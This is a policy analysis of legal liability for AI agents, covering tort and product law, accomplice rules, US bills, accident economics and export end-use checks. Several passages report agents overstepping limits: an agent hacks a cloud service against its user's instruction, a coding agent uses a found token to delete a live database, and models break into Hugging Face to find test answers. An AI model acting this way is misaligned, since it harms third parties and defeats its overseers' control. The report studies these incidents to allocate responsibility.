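Victims in the last three rows would have to use contract law or other national rules. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made carelessness easier to prove in national courts, but withdrew it in 2025.

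### American negligence and product law

In the United States, most of this law comes from state courts. A person who sues for negligence must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused a kind of loss the law compensates. An agent platform might fail to take reasonable care by letting new customers' agents spend without limit, or by ignoring repeated reports that its agents exceed their permissions. However, American courts generally don't let people recover purely financial losses caused by a stranger's negligence. Someone injured by an agent-controlled machine therefore has a much stronger claim than a shop that loses a day's sales because an agent crashed its website.

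Product liability law recognises defects in manufacture, design and warnings. For a design defect, many courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the harm. A claimant could argue that the platform should have made its agent ask before deleting files. Courts haven't settled whether software is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against the maker of the Character.AI chatbot to proceed, to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas in its conversations.

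A different rule protects suppliers of sound components. A company that sells a sound valve isn't liable just because a customer fitted it to a badly designed boiler, unless the company played a substantial part in integrating it into the boiler's design. A model provider would argue that its model is likewise a sound component. This defence would be strong if the platform had added payment tools without any limit. It would be weaker if the model tends to evade restrictions, because the model may then not be sound, or if the provider's engineers helped the platform design its agent. The rule could therefore discourage model providers from helping customers make their agents safer.

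Under the learned-intermediary rule, a drug manufacturer usually meets its duty to warn patients by warning the prescribing doctor. A platform might similarly claim that it had to warn only the deployer. But a doctor has training and a licence, and decides whether the drug suits each patient, while a retailer's personnel officer may know nothing about how a model fails. For suppliers of industrial materials, courts apply a broader version that depends on whether the supplier could reasonably rely on the buyer to act on the warning. This version would suit agent platforms better, because a platform could rely more on a bank's security team than on a two-person shop. Both versions concern only the duty to warn, so neither would excuse a bad design.

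Negligent entrustment applies when somebody hands a dangerous thing to a person they know, or have reason to know, is likely to misuse it, such as lending a car to an obviously drunk driver. The comparison would be fairly close if a platform kept serving the supposed security-testing firm after several companies had complained of break-ins. But a platform that never asks its customers any questions will seldom know that a particular customer is dangerous. Courts have also mostly applied the rule to physical objects and physical injuries, so a claimant would have to persuade a court to extend it to an online service.

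### When does a supplier become an accomplice?

A crime victim may also claim that the supplier aided the crime. Two unanimous US Supreme Court decisions make such a claim difficult unless the supplier did more than provide a general service.

In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in a terrorist attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Google and Facebook, arguing that the companies knew the Islamic State group was using their services to recruit and raise money and had done too little to stop it. The US Supreme Court ruled that this was not aiding and abetting, because the companies had treated the group's supporters like any other users and the relatives had not connected the services to this particular attack. An accomplice has to take part in wrongdoing consciously and culpably, and failing to remove bad users usually does not meet that standard.

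In *Smith and Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), Mexico sued seven American gun manufacturers. It alleged that they kept supplying the trade knowing that some dealers sold guns to people who smuggled them to drug cartels. The manufacturers mostly sold through distributors, and Mexico did not identify particular unlawful sales that they had assisted. The Supreme Court held that knowing some dealers would break the law, and declining to impose stricter controls on them, did not make the manufacturers accomplices.

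A model provider resembles the gun manufacturers, since it may sell to platforms that sell to deployers it has never dealt with. It would not become an accomplice just by knowing that some of those deployers were criminals. The result could differ for a supplier that gave a known criminal special help. In *Taamneh* the Court pointed to a 1943 case in which a drug company had mailed a doctor far more morphine than a legitimate practice would need. An agent platform that customised its hacking tools for a firm it knew was robbing people would be closer to that drug company than to Twitter.

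These decisions don't protect AI companies from negligence claims, which can depend on what a company should have known. A federal statute shields gun manufacturers from most lawsuits over criminal misuse of their products, but Congress has passed no equivalent for AI. Even so, a company worried about accomplice liability has little reason to learn more about its customers.

### New American rules and proposals

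California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, rules out one defence. Anita Srinivasan explains in a post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal* that anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system can't argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law doesn't make them automatically liable. A defendant can still argue that it didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it or that another company was at fault. If the travel agency's agent wiped a hotel's booking system, neither the agency nor the platform could defend itself by saying the agent acted autonomously, but each could argue that the other was at fault.

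The federal government has so far preferred liability to new safety rules. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House adviser David Sacks consider existing liability law more effective than new regulation. On 9 October a new White House task force warned developers to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm, but it named no specific penalty. Eastland also quotes Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, who considers it unsettled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm, or whether users share responsibility for their instructions.

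Criminal law has a more basic gap. The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires proof of intent, so if an agent breaks into a computer without being asked, prosecutors may find no human who intended the break-in. Gabriel Weil, a law professor quoted in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026), warned that an agent might do something for which a person would be prosecuted, and that existing law might hold nobody responsible. That slightly overstates the gap in civil law, where a victim can sue over carelessness without proving intent, but Weil is right that the victim might lose.

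Two proposals from October 2026 would change this. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October. According to a Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), the bill would amend the hacking statute to make both operators and developers of agents liable, with criminal and civil penalties. An operator would be liable for knowingly letting its agent recklessly cause damage by hacking. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. The test for developers is easier to meet, because almost every developer of a capable coding agent now knows that it can hack. Most cases against developers would therefore depend on which safeguards were reasonable.

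Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would go further. According to Stanciuc, it would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, a standard known as strict liability. The law professor Paul Ohm also recommended strict liability to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September, as reported in Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the draft act would also make it easier for third parties to sue developers.

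The proposed AI LEAD Act of 2025 would classify AI systems as products. According to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary, the federal government, states and private claimants could sue developers on grounds including defective design and failure to warn. The bill would override state law only where the two conflicted, so states could still give injured people stronger protection.

### What if everyone took reasonable care?

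The central example in the Singapore paper is a useful test of negligence law because no one is obviously to blame. IMDA convened more than 20 people from government, universities, law firms and companies, including employees of OpenAI, Google and Meta. They discussed a fictional user, Alice, whose personal AI assistant can operate her computer. She tells it to ask her before doing anything sensitive or high-impact. She then asks it to sign her up for a popular class when booking opens at midnight.

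The agent needs a document containing Alice's details, but the cloud service that stores it is down for maintenance. The agent hacks into the service, which prolongs the outage and exposes other customers' documents. Some of those customers later lose money to identity theft. The agent's written reasoning shows that it recognised the hack as a high-impact action but went ahead because Alice was asleep and the class might fill up.

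A negligence claim could fail at several points. A court might decide that the company selling the assistant owed no duty to people with whom it had no relationship. If there was a duty, the claimants would have to show what each party should have done differently:

- **The model developer** could have trained the model to follow instructions more reliably, and told other companies how often it failed to ask for confirmation.
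- **The tool supplier** provided software that clicked where the agent told it to click, and the software worked correctly.
- **The company selling the assistant** could have tested whether it would break the law to finish a task, and added better ways for users to supervise it.
- **Alice** could have watched the agent all night, but then she would hardly have needed an agent.

The group also disagreed about whether the harm was foreseeable. Courts generally require that a defendant could have foreseen the type of harm, but not exactly how it would happen. A company that deploys a trading agent can foresee financial losses, even if it never imagines that the agent will steal from other people's accounts. But hacking a cloud service seems very different from booking a class, and some members thought a court might find the resulting losses too remote.

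That argument has weakened since the paper appeared in May 2026. Two months later, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to a test. A company that sells a capable agent now has good reason to foresee that the agent might hack somebody to finish a task.

The group accepted that the incident could happen even if all of these parties took reasonable care. Negligence law would then leave the losses with the cloud service and its customers, who had the least control over the agent. Under one form of strict liability that the group considered, the victims could claim from any of several companies, which would then divide the cost among themselves. Critics in the group worried that this would treat careful companies the same as careless ones, though careful companies would cause fewer accidents and so pay less. Their worry about unlimited claims is harder to answer, because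 one agent can harm thousands of strangers. The group discussed capping the amount, or limiting strict liability to high-risk uses or consumer products, but made no recommendation.

### The deleted database

An incident in April 2026 involved four companies. According to the commentator Markus Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, was using a coding agent from Cursor that ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of a system used for testing, when it ran into a problem with its credentials and tried to fix it without asking. In an unrelated file, it found an access token (a string of characters that works like a password) for PocketOS's cloud provider and used it to delete a storage volume that contained the live database. The backups were stored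 close by and were also lost.

Each company controlled something that could have prevented or reduced the loss. The table lists what a company in each role normally controls.

| Company | What it controls | A precaution it could take |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, the model provider | How the model tends to respond when it lacks permission | Train the model to stop and report the problem |
| Cursor, the coding tool | Which actions the agent can take without approval | Require a person to approve deletions |
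| The cloud provider | What a token allows, and how deletion works | Restrict tokens, delay permanent deletion and keep backups separate |
| PocketOS, the customer | Which files and tokens the agent can find | Keep live tokens away from the agent and store a backup elsewhere |

The loss probably required a failure at every level. A more cautious model would not have used the token, and a token without permission to delete anything would have prevented the loss whatever the model did. The law allows one loss to have several causes, so none of the four could avoid liability by showing only that another could have prevented it. IMDA, which cites the incident, notes that it happened despite safeguards, so a court would also have to consider whether those safeguards were adequate.

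PocketOS would still struggle to recover its losses from the other three. The EU directive wouldn't help even if it had been in force, because it excludes claims by companies and losses of data used for professional purposes. In an American court, the rule against recovering purely financial losses would obstruct a negligence claim, and the defendants would point out that PocketOS had left a powerful token where its agent could read it. Its best claims would probably be under its contracts with Cursor and the cloud provider, but software contracts commonly limit damages.

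The car rental businesses that relied on the database are in a better position because they could claim against PocketOS under their own contracts without proving which of the four companies was most at fault. Because PocketOS used the agent, AB 316 would prevent it from arguing as a defense in a California court that the agent had acted autonomously. PocketOS, the smallest company in the chain, might therefore have to pay first and then try to recover the money from much larger ones.

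### Tracing causes through chains of agents

The PocketOS case involved one agent, and investigators could identify the token and the command it used. Many newer systems divide a task among several agents from different companies. A coordinating agent splits the request into parts and, while the task is running, chooses other agents or tools to do them. There may be no person who approved that combination or even knows about it.

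Suppose the travel agency's coordinating agent has to book a trip for an Indian citizen who lives in London. It asks another company's agent to check the visa rules, but describes the customer only as "a traveller from London". The second agent assumes that she is British and consults a third company's database, which correctly reports that British citizens don't need a visa. The coordinating agent buys a non-refundable ticket and the airline refuses to let her board. The visa agent answered the question it received, and the error occurred when the coordinating agent left her citizenship out of the request. Nobody may ever find that error unless somebody recorded the message.

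Srinivasan identifies three legal rules that work badly in these cases. The rule on component parts assumes that a manufacturer chose the parts, but here an agent chose them during the task. The rules that make a principal responsible for an agent assume that somebody authorised the agent to act, and that authority becomes unclear when one company's agent delegates to another's. Courts can divide damages among several wrongdoers, but they need evidence of what each contributed.

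Even complete logs may not explain why a model acted as it did. IMDA's group noted that a model's written reasoning doesn't always accurately describe how it reached a decision. Finding the cause might require experts to examine training data that the model provider considers a trade secret. Some members thought courts could handle such cases as they handle other complicated accidents, while others thought a claimant would find it nearly impossible to identify what went wrong.

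Srinivasan proposes that regulators require a record of every handover between agents, including the instructions, the output and the developer of each agent. Every agent would also need a verifiable identity, because a record is of little use if nobody can tell whose agent it describes. Senator Mark Warner's draft bill on agents that act for consumers would also require real-time records that the user can review, and would ban passing authority to other agents without the user's specific consent, according to FindKnowDo's *Senator Warner Circulates Draft Bill on AI Agents*. In the visa example, the records would show where the customer's nationality was lost. The consent rule would probably help less, because few travellers would refuse a routine visa check.

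Srinivasan also suggests presuming that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible unless it can prove otherwise. That developer is often well placed to keep the records, and the presumption would give it a strong reason to do so. The presumption could be unfair when a specialist agent made the mistake, but the developer could then use its records to show this. The traveller may not need this evidence, since she bought the trip from the travel agency and can claim from it. Tracing the fault matters most when the agency wants to recover what it paid her, when it can't afford to pay, or when the injured person never dealt with it.

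## Who should carry which duty in principle?

Liability law determines who pays after an accident. Economists who study accidents ask how to divide the cost so that each company takes every precaution worth its price and no others. Their answers depend on figures nobody has for AI agents, but they show which facts should matter when lawmakers divide duties between model providers, agent platforms and deployers.

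### The cheapest cost avoider

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should mainly keep down the combined cost of accidents and their prevention. On this view, a precaution that costs more than the harm it prevents is a waste. Calabresi would make the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can avoid the accident at the lowest cost, bear the loss. Posner (2005), in *Guido Calabresi's The Costs of Accidents*, criticises much of the book but thinks this idea deserves its influence.

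The rule relies on self-interest. Suppose agents on one platform keep booking the same hotel room twice. The platform could fix the fault once. Otherwise, every travel agency would have to check each booking by hand. If the platform has to pay for the duplicate rooms, it will fix the fault because that is cheaper, and no regulator has to tell it how.

If bargaining cost nothing, it wouldn't matter who had to pay, since an agency that bore the loss could pay the platform to fix the fault. As Schäfer and Schönenberger (1998) explain in an encyclopedia article on liability, Calabresi's rule is for cases where bargaining is too expensive. Platforms and deployers have contracts and can bargain to some extent, but rejected job applicants can't bargain with either.

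In *Hacia un test para determinar la responsabilidad objetiva*, the Spanish translation of an article on strict liability, Calabresi and Hirschoff (1972) have courts apply the rule by asking who is best placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on that comparison. They accept that one party may be better at comparing and another at acting, so that a court has to weigh their advantages. This will be common with agents, since the deployer knows what is at stake and the platform controls what the agent may do.

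### When several companies can take care

Calabresi's rule works best when one party can prevent the accident alone. Schäfer and Schönenberger point out that it's less suitable when the cheapest result requires more than one party to take care. Suppose, for example, that a deployer's agent has a 4% chance each year of causing outsiders a loss of $1 million, an average loss of $40,000 a year. Each company can take one precaution, and the reductions in risk add up.

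| Precaution | Yearly cost | Cut in the yearly chance of loss | Average saving if the loss is $1 million | Average saving if the loss is $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer has a person review the agent's work | $6,000 | 2 percentage points | $20,000 | $2 million |
| Platform limits the agent's permissions | $2,000 | 1 point | $10,000 | $1 million |
| Model provider inquires into the deployer's purpose | $9,000 | Half a point | $5,000 | $500,000 |

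With a $1 million loss, only the review and the permission limits are worth doing. Together they cost $8,000 and leave an average loss of $10,000, for a total of $18,000. Adding the inquiry would raise the total to $22,000.

The platform has the cheapest precaution, but it shouldn't bear the whole loss, because the deployer would then have no reason to pay for review and the total cost would be $32,000. If the deployer alone were liable, the total would be $26,000, unless the deployer paid the platform to add the limits. A dispute about workplace injuries suggests that this problem can arise in practice. Calabresi claims that accidents fell greatly once employers had to compensate injured workers regardless of fault. Posner replies that the effect is unclear, and that the change may have increased injuries by making workers less careful.

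Splitting every loss in fixed shares can also fail. If the deployer always paid a quarter of each loss, review would save it $5,000 a year but cost $6,000.

A negligence rule works better. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed that a person is careless if they skip a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the size of the loss. A court applying this test would expect the deployer to review and the platform to limit permissions. If the platform has set its limits, a deployer that skips review faces a 3% chance of paying $1 million, or $30,000 on average, so it will spend the $6,000 on review. The platform can reason the same way about spending $2,000 on permission limits.

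This rule also has weaknesses. The court has to know roughly what each precaution costs and achieves. Companies that take proper care pay nothing for the harm that remains, so they may run agents that do more harm than good. If this agent earned the two companies $12,000 a year, they would keep $4,000 after paying for their precautions, while outsiders lost an average of $10,000. Strict liability would make the companies give up such an agent. The rule also depends on victims suing. Schäfer and Schönenberger note that if only half of them do, courts could restore the incentive by doubling the damages. But raising damages won't help if rejected applicants never learn that the ranking was unfair, so there is good reason to impose some duties before any harm occurs.

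If the possible loss is $100 million, the $9,000 inquiry prevents an average loss of $500,000 and is clearly worth doing. It breaks even at a possible loss of $1.8 million, so a duty to inquire should depend on what is at stake in the deployment. A provider can't know the stakes without asking, which suggests a cheap first question for everyone and a full inquiry only where the answer is worrying.

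In practice, the value of one precaution usually depends on the others. If the reviewer would already catch most of what the permission limits block, the limits might no longer be worth $2,000. If the deployer is a criminal, its review prevents nothing, so the upstream precautions matter much more.

### Deployers that cannot pay

The threat of damages has little effect on a company with few assets. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) studies people and firms that could cause more harm than they can pay for. Someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that costs others $100,000 the same as one that costs $30,000, because either would take everything they own.

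Suppose the possible loss is $100 million and all three precautions are in place, leaving a half-percent chance of that loss each year. The deployer could remove the remaining risk with a $50,000 safeguard, such as running the agent on an isolated network. Since the safeguard would prevent an average loss of $500,000 a year, it is worth having for society as a whole. But if the deployer is worth only $500,000, its own average loss is half a percent of that, or $2,500, and it will refuse to spend the $50,000. The safeguard would pay for itself only if the deployer were worth at least $10 million.

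The same deployer would still pay for human review, which costs $6,000 and reduces its own average loss by $10,000. Deployers with few assets therefore drop the expensive precautions first. Having few assets also encourages small firms to take on work that is too dangerous for them, because they keep the fees and can lose only what they have.

Shavell finds that the problem is less severe under negligence than under strict liability. For example, a deployer worth $250,000 might still face a 3% chance of loss after its platform limits permissions. Under strict liability, review would save the deployer $5,000 a year, so it wouldn't pay $6,000 for that review. Under negligence, it would pay the $6,000, because review would free it from liability altogether and save it $7,500.

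Few such firms will insure themselves voluntarily. If the deployer worth $500,000 bought cover for $100 million, 99.5% of the premium would pay for losses it would never have borne. The state could make insurance compulsory, which works well if insurers can check a customer's precautions and charge accordingly. If they can't, Shavell shows that compulsory full cover would leave the customer no reason to take care. An insurer could probably confirm that an agent has a spending limit, but it would be harder to tell whether the person reviewing the agent's work was paying attention.

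Shavell discusses several other remedies:

- Regulators can require a minimum level of assets. This also shuts out firms that could afford the average harm they cause, though not the worst case.
- Regulators can require the safeguard itself before a firm may operate. This works however poor the firm is, but the regulator has to know which safeguards to demand.
- Courts can extend liability to a related party, provided that it has assets of its own and can control what the firm does.
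- Prosecutors can threaten prison, which may deter people who have no money to lose, but punishment is expensive for society.

The third remedy is the main economic argument for holding upstream companies responsible for poorer deployers. The argument is stronger for a platform, which could make an isolated network a condition of service, than for a model provider that has no contract with the deployer. Pommey (2026) supports the general point by showing that when the parties that cause an accident can't pay in full, it matters how a regulator divides penalties among them, contrary to a standard result in economics. Pommey also shows that in some cases the regulator should penalise only the party that hired another to take care.

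### When should a platform police its customers?

Some deployers intend to do harm, and a platform could stop them by refusing to serve them. *Gatekeepers* (Kraakman, 1986) examines laws that make third parties liable for failing to refuse service to wrongdoers, such as rules that hold accountants and lawyers responsible for their clients' frauds. It sets four conditions for such a law.

A platform should have to police misconduct only when it is serious and practicable penalties against the wrongdoers can't deter it. A fake security-testing firm that breaks into computers from a country beyond the reach of the police would meet both conditions. A travel agency that misleads its customers about refunds probably wouldn't, because a regulator can find and fine it. Platforms should therefore have to police a short list of grave uses and leave ordinary lawbreaking to the authorities.

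The law should also impose a duty on a gatekeeper only when the gatekeeper lacks enough reason of its own to step in. A platform doesn't need a law to make it look for customers who pay with stolen cards, because it loses the money. But it earns fees from a customer who robs strangers, and may lose nothing unless the crime becomes public.

Next, the gatekeeper must be able to stop the misconduct reliably, whatever the wrongdoer wants and whatever other suppliers offer. A platform would have to control something that a criminal can't easily get elsewhere. This is probably the hardest condition to meet. If every platform had the duty, a rejected customer couldn't simply move to a competitor, but they could still turn to an open-weight model, as Hugging Face did. The case for gatekeeping is therefore strongest where the platform or model offers much more than the free alternatives.

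Finally, the law must be able to get gatekeepers to detect misconduct at a reasonable cost. Whether they can detect it is a practical question for later, but the cost depends heavily on how rare wrongdoers are. Suppose a full inquiry into one customer costs $9,000 and never fails. If one customer in 1,000 is dishonest, investigating everyone costs $9 million for each dishonest customer found. If the platform investigates only customers who want hacking tools, and one in 20 of those is dishonest, the cost falls to $180,000. On these figures, a duty to investigate everyone would be hard to justify, but investigating a risky minority could be well worth the cost.

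Platforms will also turn away some honest customers. Rejecting an honest security firm loses a platform one customer's fees, but if it accepts a criminal it may have to pay for a disaster, so it will tend to refuse doubtful cases. Van Loo, in *The New Gatekeepers*, describes how regulators already require firms to write inspection rights into their contracts and to punish business partners that break the rules. He sees this as useful for regulators short of resources, but warns that bad design could create "an expansive area of unaccountable authority". A rejected security firm would need some way to appeal.

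### Can a weak rule make AI less safe?

A rule for one company can also change what its suppliers do. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) studies this with a mathematical game between a producer of general-purpose AI and a specialist that adapts the technology to a particular use.

1. A regulator announces a minimum level of safety for one or both players.
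2. The players agree how to share the revenue.
3. The producer develops the technology to some level of safety.
4. The specialist can raise that level further, but can't lower it.
5. The players share the revenue, which rises in proportion to the final level of safety.

If either player withdraws, both earn nothing. Both care only about profit and always obey the rules. In the simplest version, each player's cost is the square of the safety it adds, so adding twice as much costs four times as much. Revenue equals the final safety level, *s*. If the producer adds *p*, the specialist adds the rest, and they share revenue equally, the producer's profit is *s*/2 − *p*² and the specialist's is *s*/2 − (*s* − *p*)².

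With no regulation, each player raises safety by 0.25, because going further would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. The table compares this with two kinds of regulation. Its figures come from applying Laufer and colleagues' formulas to an equal revenue split.

| Minimum safety | Producer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Producer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
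| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.49 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 for the producer and 1 for the specialist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A minimum of 0.49 makes the product slightly less safe than it would be with no rule, even though it was already at 0.50. Without the rule, a producer that cut back would end up with a less safe product and less revenue. Under the rule, the specialist has to make up the shortfall, so the producer can add nothing and still collect half the revenue while the specialist does all the work for almost no profit.

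At an equal split, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 has this effect. Below 0.375, the producer earns more by carrying on as before. Laufer and colleagues prove that, for any revenue split that gives every player a share, some minimum lowers safety. In their worked example, safety still falls to 0.49 when the players renegotiate their shares after hearing the rule, although the producer then does half the work and takes about 88% of the revenue.

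Minimums of 0.5 for the producer and 1 for the specialist double the level of safety and leave both players richer. A promise alone couldn't achieve this, because once the producer had added 0.5, the specialist could add only 0.25 and earn 0.3125 instead of 0.25. The producer would expect this and invest less from the start. Regulation makes the promise believable, which may help explain why some companies ask for it. But if the regulator raised both minimums in the same proportion, the players would be worse off than without regulation once the minimums passed 0.75 and 1.5, and would abandon the product once they passed 1 and 2.

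Laufer and colleagues also ran almost 50,000 simulated games in which the players invest in performance as well as safety. Rules still backfired when the minimum safety level was just below what the players would choose without regulation and applied mainly to the specialist. In a separate example with one producer and three specialists, a minimum for the specialists alone reduced safety in two of the three uses. Adding a minimum for the producer avoided this.

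The game leaves out much that matters for agents, including a separate agent platform, competing producers, dishonest specialists and the need to check whether players comply. In the game, safety brings in revenue, so the players have a reason to provide it even without regulation. But a retailer may pay little extra for a tool that treats rejected applicants fairly, because the applicants bear the harm. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) models a similar problem for agents that operate people's online accounts, and finds that agent providers invest too little in safety when others bear some of the risk.

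The game also treats safety as one quantity that either player can supply. A retailer's human reviewer can't replace training that teaches a model to respect its permissions, so a producer's cutback could do more damage than it does in the game. But a model provider with thousands of customers in different trades is unlikely to make its model less safe for all of them because one trade has a new rule. Nobody has measured how often such rules backfire in practice. The risk is probably greatest when a law requires slightly less of deployers than they already achieve and nothing of their suppliers.

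## What do end-use certificates achieve?

For decades, governments have required exporters of weapons and sensitive technology to ask what their customers will do with the goods. The main tool is the end-use certificate, a buyer's signed statement of who will use a controlled good and for what. Many of these goods are dual-use, with both civilian and military uses, so an exporter, much like an agent platform, cannot tell from the product whether a customer is honest.

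### One order from start to finish

Suppose a hospital group in the United Arab Emirates orders ten American servers containing advanced AI chips and says it will use them to analyse medical scans. The same chips could help design weapons, so the seller needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that controls dual-use exports.

1. The hospital group signs a statement that names the end user, the address and the purpose. It promises not to resell the servers or move them to another country without permission. For weapons, the buyer's government often has to issue the certificate itself.
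2. The seller compares the names of everyone involved, including shipping agents, with government lists. The best known is the Entity List, whose members can't receive many American goods without a special licence.
3. The seller looks for warning signs, which the US rules call red flags. The buyer may refuse installation and training, offer cash for very expensive equipment, or give a freight company's address as the final destination. The seller has to resolve any such sign before it ships.
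4. The seller applies for the licence. BIS can refuse it or attach conditions, such as limits on who may use the servers. Officials sometimes visit the buyer before they decide, which is called a pre-licence check.
5. The limits stay with the servers after delivery. If the hospital group later wants to sell them to a company in Kazakhstan, it needs American permission, even though neither company is American.
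6. An official may visit the hospital to see whether the servers are there and doing what the buyer said they would. This is a post-shipment verification.

Until an official visits, the case for the sale rests largely on the hospital group's own statements about itself. The certificate still has some value if nobody ever checks it. An honest buyer learns the limits from it, and a dishonest one has to lie in writing, which gives prosecutors something to charge. But it doesn't physically prevent diversion, the passing of goods to an undeclared user or use.

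### What a seller counts as knowing

US rules forbid a seller to go ahead if it knows that the buyer will break them. To stop sellers from staying ignorant by asking no questions, the regulations define knowledge to include awareness of a high probability that something is true. Officials can infer that awareness if a seller consciously disregarded facts it had or deliberately avoided learning more. A salesperson who tells the hospital's agent to leave the final destination out of an email therefore makes the seller's position worse.

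The seller has no general duty to investigate whether the customer's statements are true unless a red flag appears or a specific rule requires it. The government can impose civil penalties for many violations without proving that the seller acted knowingly, but a criminal conviction requires proof that the violation was wilful.

In July 2025 BIS announced a $95 million penalty against Cadence Design Systems, which sells software and hardware for designing chips. Cadence had supplied a Chinese military university that was on the Entity List and ordered under another name. Some employees of Cadence's Chinese subsidiary knew who the customer really was and kept this from the company's export compliance staff. Screening the name on the order would not have revealed the university's identity, but the company was still responsible for what its employees knew.

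Such a standard would improve on the accomplice rules in *Taamneh*, which give an AI company little reason to learn about its customers. But like negligent entrustment, it would do little about a platform that asks new customers only for an email address and a payment card, because the platform would see few red flags. The standard works best alongside a separate duty to collect basic facts about customers.

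### How many deliveries does anyone check?

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025 records 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries, only 54 of them before shipment. The bureau processed about 30,500 licence applications in calendar 2025, so it made roughly one pre-shipment visit to a buyer for every 560 applications. If each of the 1,840 checks had concerned a different application, they would have covered about 6% of applications. The true share is lower because officials also check exports that need no licence.

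Checks cover an even smaller share of all trade, which the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) puts at less than 1% of the items exported each year. BIS objects to this comparison because most American exports are outside its authority and many, such as crops, pose no security risk. This is fair, but the bureau didn't offer a better figure, and it rejected the auditors' recommendation to work out how many high-risk shipments it should check. During the audit period, BIS had 11 export control officers and one analyst, based in ten places worldwide.

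The audit concerned 676 checks, from fiscal 2022 and 2023, on goods that might reach Russia or Belarus.

| Rating | Meaning | Checks | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | The buyer was using the goods as agreed | 544 | 80% |
| Unfavourable | There were signs of a violation, such as diversion | 38 | 6% |
| Unverified | The officer couldn't complete the check | 94 | 14% |

The State Department runs a separate programme, Blue Lantern, for weapons and other defence exports. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense export checks find compliance improvements*, a law firm's summary of the programme's annual report, officials began more than 390 checks in fiscal 2025 and closed more than 350, of which 27% were unfavourable. The most common cause was a refusal to cooperate, in 55 cases. In 20 cases officials couldn't confirm that the buyer had ordered or received the goods, and in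 nine they couldn't confirm that the buyer existed. Commerce would probably have rated many of these cases unverified, so Blue Lantern's 27% is best compared with the 20% of Commerce's checks that were either unfavourable or unverified.

Visits are only useful if somebody acts on the results. In one case from the audit, a company did not respond to the officer's request for a check and had no premises in Hong Kong, where the goods had supposedly gone. The officer recommended adding it to the Unverified List, which makes further exports to a company harder, but nobody nominated it. Of the 94 unverified checks, 15 involved a party that staff never put on the bureau's internal watch list, and adding another party took 706 days. Auditors also reviewed the files for 157 checks and found that 111 lacked shipping records or other supporting evidence.

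Arms transfers between governments have a similar problem. *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that the Defense Department was tracking more than 150 incidents that might have broken the terms of American arms transfers. The State Department had reported three violations to Congress since 2019, and GAO concluded that the department couldn't show whether it had assessed most of the known incidents against the legal test for reporting them. Inspectors can also have a conflict of interest. In a report on firearms, GAO described how Commerce Department staff who promote American exports to a foreign distributor may later have to inspect that distributor.

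### Why the results don't give a diversion rate

BIS found problems in almost 20% of its Russia-related checks and argues that this shows the checks work. The result shows that officials can find suspicious buyers, but it doesn't mean that buyers divert 20% of exports, because officials choose to check cases that already look doubtful.

Suppose a country makes 10,000 controlled exports a year. Of these, 500 look suspicious, and buyers divert 100 of them, or 20%. Buyers also divert 95 of the 9,500 that look innocent, or 1%. If officials check 200 of the suspicious exports, they will find about 40 diversions and report a failure rate of 20%. The true rate is just under 2%, and nearly half of all diversions are among the innocent-looking exports. Officials would discover this only by checking a random sample of those exports too.

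Changes over time are hard to interpret for the same reason. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense export checks find continued problems* puts Blue Lantern's unfavourable share at more than one-third in fiscal 2024. It then fell to 27%, which might mean that buyers behaved better or that officials picked different cases. In South and Central Asia the share rose from 17% to 50%, but the region had only about 16 new checks in 2025, or 4% of the total, so a handful of cases could explain the change. Commerce's figures have a further weakness, because the staff who selected exports for checking had no common method. One employee looked back 12 months for suspicious transactions and another five years.

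Inspections that find no violations can also be misleading. In 2017, Germany began inspecting some of the small arms it had exported, after requiring buyers to consent to visits in their end-use certificates. The first inspection, in India, found the weapons where they should have been, and the government reported no violations from the other early visits. But these were a few announced visits to consenting state buyers. They may well have encouraged those buyers to keep good records, but they can't show how often private dealers pass weapons on.

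### AI chips and false end users

Recent prosecutions show how false end users get past paperwork checks. In November 2025, prosecutors in Florida alleged that a group had bought 400 Nvidia chips through Janford Realtor, a company that had never handled a property sale, and sent them to China through Malaysia and Thailand. An order for AI chips from a real estate company is an obvious red flag. In a Texas case, the owner of a company called Hao Global pleaded guilty after he and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia chips, using shipping papers that misdescribed the goods and hid their destination.

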